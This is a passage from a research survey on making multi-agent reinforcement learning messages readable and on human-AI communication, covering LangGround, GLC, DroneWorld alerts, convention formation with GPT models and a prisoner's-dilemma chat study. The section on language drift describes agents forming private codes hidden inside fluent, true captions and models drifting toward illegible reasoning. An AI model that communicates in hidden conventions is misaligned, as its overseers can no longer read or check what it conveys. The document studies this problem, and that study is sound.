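Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, tied the codes to actual sentences. They had language-model agents play a team game through a text interface, and recorded what each one saw, did and wrote. Software turned each written message into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. The researchers then trained smaller agents, whose messages were also lists of 256 numbers, to minimize

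L = L_RL + λ × sum of [1 − cos(c, h)].

L_RL is the usual loss from playing the game, c is the agent's message, and h is the embedding of the sentence the language model wrote when it had the same observation and took the same action. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the penalty shrinks as the direction of c gets closer to that of h.

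The software translates an agent's message for a person by looking up the recorded sentence with the closest embedding, so the agent never composes a sentence itself. The displayed sentence will be fluent because a language model wrote it, but it may not fit the situation.

Li and colleagues tested this method, called LangGround, in two games. In predator–prey, agents search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. In the harder version they see only their own square, so they depend on messages. In the rescue game, three specialists with different wire cutters must find bombs and cut their wires in the right colour order. The baselines included unrestricted vectors (IC3Net), messages trained so that a decoder could rebuild what the sender saw (aeComm), VQ-VIB, prototypes and agents that sent no messages.

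Agents trained with LangGround finished about as quickly as those trained with the best competing methods in predator–prey, and faster than all of them in the rescue game. Tying messages to sentences did not visibly hurt performance and may have improved it.

These results don't show that readability made the agents better, because the examples came from a language model that already played competently. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the examples also taught the agents what to notice and how to act. To isolate the effect of language, a control group could train on the same examples with each sentence replaced by an arbitrary code. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents trained to describe their observations in words also did better than agents that invented their own codes.

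LangGround needs example sentences for most situations. On a larger grid, Li and colleagues supplied them for only some situations and checked the agents' messages in the others. The average cosine similarity was 0.67 when the examples covered 75% of situations, 0.30 at 50% and 0.19 at 25%. A player who leads the agent into an unusual situation could therefore see a fluent sentence that has little to do with what the agent means.

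### GLC and the cost of short messages

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, describe a "trilemma" among performance, efficiency and interpretability. A LangGround message takes 8,192 bits (256 numbers of 32 bits each). Their method, GLC, compresses a message into symbols that take 32 bits in total. Its loss is

L = L_policy + a × L_align + b × L_recon + c × L_contra,

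where a, b and c are weights. L_policy is the loss from the game, and L_align is the same cosine penalty as in LangGround. L_recon measures how badly a decoder rebuilds the sender's view from the symbols. L_contra falls when messages sent by different agents at about the same time in one game resemble each other more than they resemble messages from other games. It is meant to keep all the agents using the same language.

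Du and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid with three predators, and a rescue game with five rooms and five bombs. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better:

| Method | Predator–prey, limited sight | Predator–prey, blind | Rescue | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 | 32 |
| LangGround | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 | 8,192 |
| IC3Net | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 | 8,192 |
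| aeComm | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 24 |
| VQ-VIB | 7.2 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 58 |
| No messages | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 | 0 |

GLC was fastest in every game. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten predators and four prey, its teams succeeded in 72% of games, compared with 58% for aeComm and 40% for LangGround. LangGround did worse than aeComm even though its messages are readable and aeComm's have no connection to language, so GLC's advantage must come partly from something other than its sentences.

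Efficiency here means bandwidth, which matters for robots on a weak radio link. A player sees only the translated sentence, not the 32 bits. Reading it takes time and attention, as in Overcooked, and none of GLC's loss terms measures either.

The conflict between performance and interpretability matters more for a command channel, and the evidence on it is fairly encouraging. In blind predator–prey, GLC needed 9.1 steps with the language penalty and 10.9 without it. In a separate test with fixed penalty weights, games took 9.9 steps at a weight of 0.1, 9.6 at 0.5 and 10.2 at 1. So some pressure towards language helped, but too much lengthened games by about half a step. In the rescue game, the strongest pressure worked best. As with LangGround, though, the language examples also carried expert knowledge of the game.

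Du and colleagues also tried raising b gradually during training, which they describe as increasing the pressure to compress. Games became shorter (8.7 steps instead of 9.6), while similarity to the reference sentences fell from 0.65 to 0.62, a difference within the margin of error. Each message still took 32 bits, so the total number of bits fell only because the games were shorter. A decoder rebuilds the sender's view better when the message keeps more information, so raising b should work against compression, which comes from the limit on the number of symbols.

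### Does "interpretable" mean that people understand?

Both teams measured interpretability by comparing the agents' messages with what the language model wrote in the same situations. They used cosine similarity, which the agents had been trained to raise, and BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that two texts share and runs from 0 to 1 here. LangGround's BLEU scores were 0.42 to 0.52, and GLC's were 0.51 to 0.65. GLC's lead in the limited-sight game may be only 0.02, because Du and colleagues appear to have swapped LangGround's results between the two versions of predator–prey.

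Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a message is correct, because one wrong digit barely affects the overlap between two sentences but can send a teammate to the wrong square. When the prey was at (1,1), Li and colleagues' example of an agent's message was "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". This would send a teammate to the wrong square, but the messages for prey at (1,1) had a BLEU score of 0.41. For prey at (1,3), the example named the correct square and the score was only 0.27.

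A better test is whether a partner can act on the messages. Both teams paired two trained agents with a language model that stood in for a person. Software translated the messages in both directions. Du and colleagues report these average numbers of steps:

| The two trained agents | Predator–prey, limited sight | Predator–prey, blind | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 7.9 | 14.2 | 18.7 |
| LangGround | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
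| aeComm | 10.3 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| No messages | 10.7 | 20.2 | 31.2 |

Each average covers only 24 games, and the results varied widely from game to game. GLC's lead over the unreadable aeComm is convincing only in the blind game, where it is about 2.8 standard errors. LangGround's leads over aeComm in predator–prey are at most 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. It did worse than aeComm in the rescue game, but that could be chance too.

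GPT-4, which stood in for the human partner, also had an advantage that a person would lack, because it had written the sentences GLC learned from. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that this matters. A GPT model described a flag, and 15 people each tried to pick it out from a set of ten. They were right 85% of the time with natural five-word descriptions and 43% with a single word. Four models averaged about the same accuracy as the people, but GPT was more accurate than people with its own descriptions in every condition.

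Neither LangGround nor GLC was tested with people, and Tucker and colleagues left such experiments with VQ-VIB to future work. The human evidence for prototypes is better, since Karten and colleagues found that people used them more successfully than one-hot tokens. For messages in English, the most useful human test is older. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, had a speaker describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it. They collected 400 human judgments per speaker, and guessing would give 50%:

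| How the speaker learned | Success with a machine partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then rewards from the game | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, with rewards used only to choose among them | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its machine partner was useless to people. People did best with a speaker whose caption writer was no longer being trained. It wrote 20 captions for each picture, and the game's rewards trained only the part that chose among them.

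For most speakers, overlap with human captions helped predict whether people would pick the right picture, but none of the automatic measures did so for the speaker people understood best. A simulated listener trained on human captions and then kept fixed was a better guide, and its success significantly predicted people's. Simulated partners can therefore be useful, especially if they learned from human language and can't adapt to the agent, but their results still need to be checked against people's.

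### When words change their meaning

Messages that start out as ordinary English can drift away from it if training continues. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with two translation agents. One turned French into English, and the other turned that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them further on image captions, with a reward that depended only on the German. The table shows BLEU scores, here from 0 to 100:

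| Further training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the German translator | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, no constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, rewarded for fluent English | 21.6 to 25.1 | 26.9 to 27.7 |
| Both, rewarded for fluent English that fits a picture | 23.7 to 26.2 | 27.8 to 28.1 |

Without a constraint, the German improved while the English got worse. One model began to use "punk" for "child", and did so in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version used "child". The second agent had learned the new meaning and could still produce the correct German word, so the reward did not reflect the error.

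Training only the German translator left the English unchanged and gained 6.1 points in German, compared with 8.2 points from training both translators. A designer could have kept readable messages and given up about a quarter of the gain.

The constraints did better still. To encourage fluency, Lee and colleagues changed the first agent's reward to

log p(German | English) + β log p(English),

where the second probability comes from a model of ordinary English and β sets its weight. This restored much of the English but did not fully protect its meaning. In one example, the message described an old man in a jacket but left out that the jacket was black. Adding a reward for matching a photograph of the scene brought the colour back. The constrained agents also produced better German than the unconstrained ones, perhaps because they had fewer strange codes to explore. In this task, then, staying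 close to English improved performance.

Agents can also develop a private code when every sentence they send is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose only among captions written by people. When the rewards trained only the part that chose the caption, the machine partner identified the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When the rewards also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the partner chose correctly, perhaps because the agents used the sentence to mean a yellow hat. Checking captions for grammar or accuracy would not reveal such a code, which is much like the hidden conventions in Hanabi.

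Drift still affects far more capable models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading language models increasingly use nonstandard and occasionally illegible language. It examines training that rewards correct final answers but puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning, and finds that the meanings of terms can change as well as the style. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that readable messages don't automatically stay readable when agents are trained to work well with each other. Developers who improve a talking teammate through self-play would therefore need to retest its messages with people, even if its scores had gone up.

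## How much needs saying: short alerts, shared shorthand and a single exchange

Messages take up attention, as players in Overcooked's burger kitchen found, and a sender can demand less of it by leaving out what the listener already knows. Hanabi players get extra meaning from short hints, but they depend on learned conventions to do so. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people can use what they know about the situation to fill in what an AI assistant's messages leave out.

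### What the listener can fill in

Their assistant uses the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of how speakers choose words and listeners interpret them. A listener who hears message u estimates how likely the speaker is to mean p:

L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p)

S(u | p) is the chance that a speaker who meant p would say u, and P(p) is how likely p seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The speaker, in turn, favours messages with a high value of

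log L(p | u) − C(u),

where C(u) is the cost of saying u. A longer message is worthwhile only if it makes the meaning clear enough to justify the extra cost.

Suppose an assistant is watching four drones and drone 3's battery runs low. The phrase "battery low" fits all four drones equally well, so the listener has only P to go on. With invented numbers, a listener whose briefing mentioned drone 3's battery might give that drone 85% and the others 5% each, while an unbriefed listener gives each drone 25%. Let the short alert cost 0.8 and the full one 1.2:

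| | "Battery low" | "Drone 3, battery low" |
|---|---|---|
| Briefed listener | log(0.85) − 0.8 = −0.96 | log(1) − 1.2 = −1.20 |
| Unbriefed listener | log(0.25) − 0.8 = −2.19 | log(1) − 1.2 = −1.20 |

The speaker should therefore use the short alert for the briefed listener and name the drone for the unbriefed one.

This version of the model deals with one message at a time. Das, Duff and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, extended it to a series of alerts about a changing scene. Their planner estimates how far each alert would correct the listener's picture of the drones:

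new belief = a + (1 − a) × old belief

Here, belief is the probability the listener assigns to a reading's true state, and a is the chance that the alert draws attention to that reading. If a is 0.85 and the old belief was 0.6, the new one is 0.94. The planner adds up these beliefs over all current problems and time steps, then picks the series of alerts with the highest total. It can't start an alert while another is playing, so the main drawback of a long alert is that it delays or displaces other warnings.

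### Two assistants in DroneWorld

Das and colleagues built a monitoring task called DroneWorld and presented it as a game in which participants supervised a mission. The screen showed 24 numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, including battery level, altitude and wind speed. The numbers changed every 2.25 seconds. In each scene, three or four of them crossed a danger threshold, and the participant had to click on them. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so people had to notice the number themselves or understand a spoken alert.

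Before each scene, a briefing told participants about some of the problems to come. It covered about 75% of them in ten well-briefed scenes and about 30% in ten less-briefed ones. Of the 114 participants whose data the researchers kept, 58 worked with the planner and 56 worked with a baseline assistant, which named every problem in full, in the order the problems arose, until it ran out of time. No participant knew there was a second kind of assistant.

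A full alert took three time steps, a short one two and a beep one. Each scene lasted seven steps, enough for two full alerts and a beep, or one full alert and two short ones. In one scene, three problems arose together in the second step, and the briefing had covered all of them. The baseline issued alerts naming drone 1's altitude and drone 2's battery before time ran out. The planner covered all three problems with the alerts "battery", "altitude" and "no-fly zone".

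These are the main results:

| | Baseline | Planner | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% | odds ratio 1.73 (p = 0.003) |
| Problems caught, well-briefed scenes | 82.4% | 85.7% | odds ratio 1.31 (p = 0.17) |
| Problems caught, less-briefed scenes | 74.5% | 86.0% | odds ratio 2.28 (p < 0.001) |
| Scenes in which people rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% | d = 0.52 (p = 0.008) |

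The odds of catching a problem were 73% higher with the planner (odds ratio 1.73). People with the planner were also better at telling real problems from harmless readings, so they weren't just clicking on everything. In less-briefed scenes, their typical time to the correct click was 548 milliseconds shorter (d = −0.45, where d is the gap in standard deviations). In well-briefed scenes, the difference was only 47 milliseconds and could easily be chance.

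People reported slightly less mental demand (d = −0.22) and frustration (d = −0.25) with the planner, although the researchers had expected incomplete alerts to feel like extra work. Neither difference was significant, so a modest increase in workload is still possible. One participant enjoyed working out the answers, while another felt that partial alerts slowed them down.

### Did people understand the short alerts?

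After a short alert, people's first click landed on a real problem that matched the alert 92.7% of the time. A random choice among the readings the alert could refer to would have done so 29.0% of the time. By the end of the scene, people had found such a problem after 95.3% of short alerts, compared with 97.9% of full ones.

Comparison with the 29% benchmark exaggerates how much people inferred, because the numbers were on the screen. Someone who heard "battery low" could look at the four battery readings and pick the worst without remembering the briefing. But Das and colleagues also found that people favoured readings they had expected to become critical, even after accounting for the number displayed. Each step up on the three-point scale of expectation raised the odds that people clicked that reading first by 58%. People apparently combined what they knew with what they saw, and they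 would probably do the same with short messages in a game.

People took 620 milliseconds longer to find the problem after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one. But the short alerts were 1,148 milliseconds shorter, so people still found the problem about half a second sooner after the alert began. The comparison somewhat favors short alerts, because the planner used them where it predicted the listener would need less help.

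### Why less-briefed people gained most

Das and colleagues found that in 800 simulated scenes, modelling the listener's beliefs helped most when the listener already knew a lot, because such a listener can fill in what more of the short alerts leave out. But with real people as listeners, it helped mostly in the scenes where they knew least.

The lists of alerts explain most of this. In well-briefed scenes, 15 of the planner's 26 alerts were short, but people already expected most of the problems and had less to gain from hearing about them. In less-briefed scenes, only 6 of its 23 alerts were short. In seven of those ten scenes, the planner gave no short alerts and two full ones, as many as the baseline. It did better by choosing different problems to announce. In one scene, the briefing had mentioned drone 2's distance but not drone 3's rotor or drone 4's wind speed. The baseline announced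 the distance and the rotor, while the planner announced the rotor and the wind speed.

Across all scenes, the planner alerted people to 94.1% of the problems missing from their briefing, compared with 38.3% for the baseline. The largest gain therefore came mostly from omitting whole messages, and much less from shortening them. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of short alerts, because the planner also differed from the baseline in which problems it raised and when. Testing a third assistant that named problems in full but skipped those in the briefing could have isolated that effect. In the less-briefed scenes, this assistant would probably have matched the planner closely.

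The planner also had two advantages that a teammate in a real game would lack. First, the researchers wrote the briefings, so they could tell the planner what each listener had heard, and people remembered the briefing in about nine scenes out of ten. An assistant that has to guess what the player knows will sometimes say "battery low" to someone who doesn't know which drone it means. Second, the planning method assumes full knowledge of how the scene will develop. This presumably helped the planner save time for late problems, of which it announced 83.2% and the baseline none.

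That person couldn't have asked, because messages in DroneWorld went only from the assistant to the participant. The assistant only gave alerts and didn't fly drones or click on anything. The study shows that people can act on incomplete warnings under time pressure, but not whether they can give incomplete orders to an agent or predict what an agent will do after a short message about its plans. An agent could understand "battery low" and still choose a different job, as the Honor of Kings agents sometimes did with map signals.

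### Building a shorthand while working

The briefings gave DroneWorld's assistant and its listeners common ground before the scene began, but teammates often have to build it as they go. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle. A helper sees a target arrangement of four patterned blocks and describes it in typed messages to a worker, who has to rebuild it from a set of 24 blocks, many of them similar. The same four blocks return in every puzzle, so a pair could soon shorten "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" to "the checkerboard".

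Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four others with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Half the people were helpers and half were workers. In half the pairs, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress, which the researchers call a shared view. Each combination of role and view had ten people.

With a shared view, human helpers used significantly fewer words as the puzzles went on (F(1, 28) = 11.67, p < 0.01), but AI helpers did not. GPT-4.1 kept repeating long descriptions when a few words would have been enough. Without a shared view, only the AI helpers used fewer words over time. Poelitz and colleagues report this drop as significant, but the published F(1, 28) = 3.91 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. They suggest that the model's messages got shorter because it was checking and clarifying less, not because it understood better. When one worker asked "is that right?",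 the AI replied that it couldn't see their progress and went on to the next block.

Pairs rebuilt the pattern correctly more often with a shared view (p < 0.001), but their accuracy did not improve from puzzle to puzzle in either condition. Human helpers therefore used fewer words without becoming more accurate. They may have relied on the snapshots to catch mistakes, which would make short descriptions less risky. Without snapshots, they tended to use coordinates and the block numbers the AI introduced, such as "ID16". These were precise, but people had to look them up or remember them. The study had no human pairs, so the comparison with how people work together rests on older research.

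The game with abstract shapes in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* supplies the missing comparison. Partners took turns describing ten figures, and went through the whole set five times. The table compares the first and last rounds:

| Pair | Words per description | Figures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20, then 6 | 81%, then 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 58, then 56 | 56%, then 99% |
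| A person and GPT-5 | about 30 in the last round | 54%, then 70% |

The two copies of GPT-5 understood each other almost perfectly by the end but hardly shortened their messages. People mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to describe shapes and angles. Telling GPT-5 to use comparisons and fewer words made messages in mixed pairs as short as those between people, but accuracy stayed well below that of human pairs. A short description only works if both partners see the figure the same way, and an instruction to be brief doesn't make them do so.

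Newer models still need to be told explicitly to shorten their descriptions. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, had pairs of identical models match pictures of baskets over five rounds. When told to be "informative but concise", GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 710. Instructions to shorten descriptions every round cut these averages by 63% and 76%. GPT-5.5 then used fewer than three words per basket in the last round and remained accurate, while GPT-5.2 became somewhat less accurate. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and no people took part.

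*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) used examples of people developing shorthand to train language models to do the same. The models improved but still developed shorthand less than people do.

### One conversation before play

Some teams may not need a growing shorthand, because one agreement at the start covers everything that follows. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied this in *Playing Against the Machine* with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

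A player's best choice depends on what the partner is going to do. The table gives a player's expected total for two simple plans against two kinds of partner:

| The player's plan | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Let q be the chance that the partner is the cooperative kind. Cooperating is the better plan when

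150q + 68(1 − q) > 105q + 85(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 17/62, or about 27%. A player who doubts the partner more than that should defect, and two such players will be stuck at 17 points a round although both would prefer 30. If the partner says "let's both cooperate" and the player finds this even moderately believable, q can rise above the threshold. The message doesn't have to explain the game or describe a complicated plan. It only has to make one of two familiar plans the expected one.

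In the experiment, 234 people played seven such games, with a new partner each time. In three of the four groups, the partner was GPT-5.2, and the players knew it was an AI. These are the shares of rounds in which people cooperated:

| Partner and chat | People cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% |

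The "single exchange" was a free-form conversation of up to three minutes before each game, so it could contain many messages. It changed people's behavior much more than the AI's. People cooperated in 58% of first rounds without chat and 92% after a conversation, while the AI nearly always cooperated in the first round either way.

Anwar and Georgalos ran the group without chat at a different university from the two AI groups with chat. The participants and procedures were similar, and a difference between student populations is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

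Chatting before every round added less than one point, though the study can't rule out a somewhat larger benefit. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated was 2 points higher with chat before every round, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval from about −6 to 10. In an earlier experiment between people, which used the same payoffs but sometimes misreported a player's choice, chatting before every round added 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further conversation had few problems to fix because the AI rarely defected first and usually did what it had said it would. That consistency may be part of the reason one conversation was enough, since people would have more to discuss with a partner who broke agreements.

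Some problems in games with AI teammates are of this kind. Two cooks can agree that one fills the pots and the other serves, and a player can tell an agent once whether to prioritize winning or the player's own score. Such an agreement stays useful while the situation it was made for lasts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs and the two choices never changed, and each player saw what the other had done. Choosing between two equally likely plans takes one bit of information. A DroneWorld scene with three problems has 2,024 possible sets of three readings among its 24, so identifying the right set takes up to log2(2,024) ≈ 11 bits, and saying when the problems will occur takes more. An early agreement can't include information that neither partner has yet. Two players who agree to attack a tower will need another message when the enemy team appears behind them. A version of the prisoner's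 dilemma in which only one player learned that the payoffs had changed would show how much a second conversation helps.
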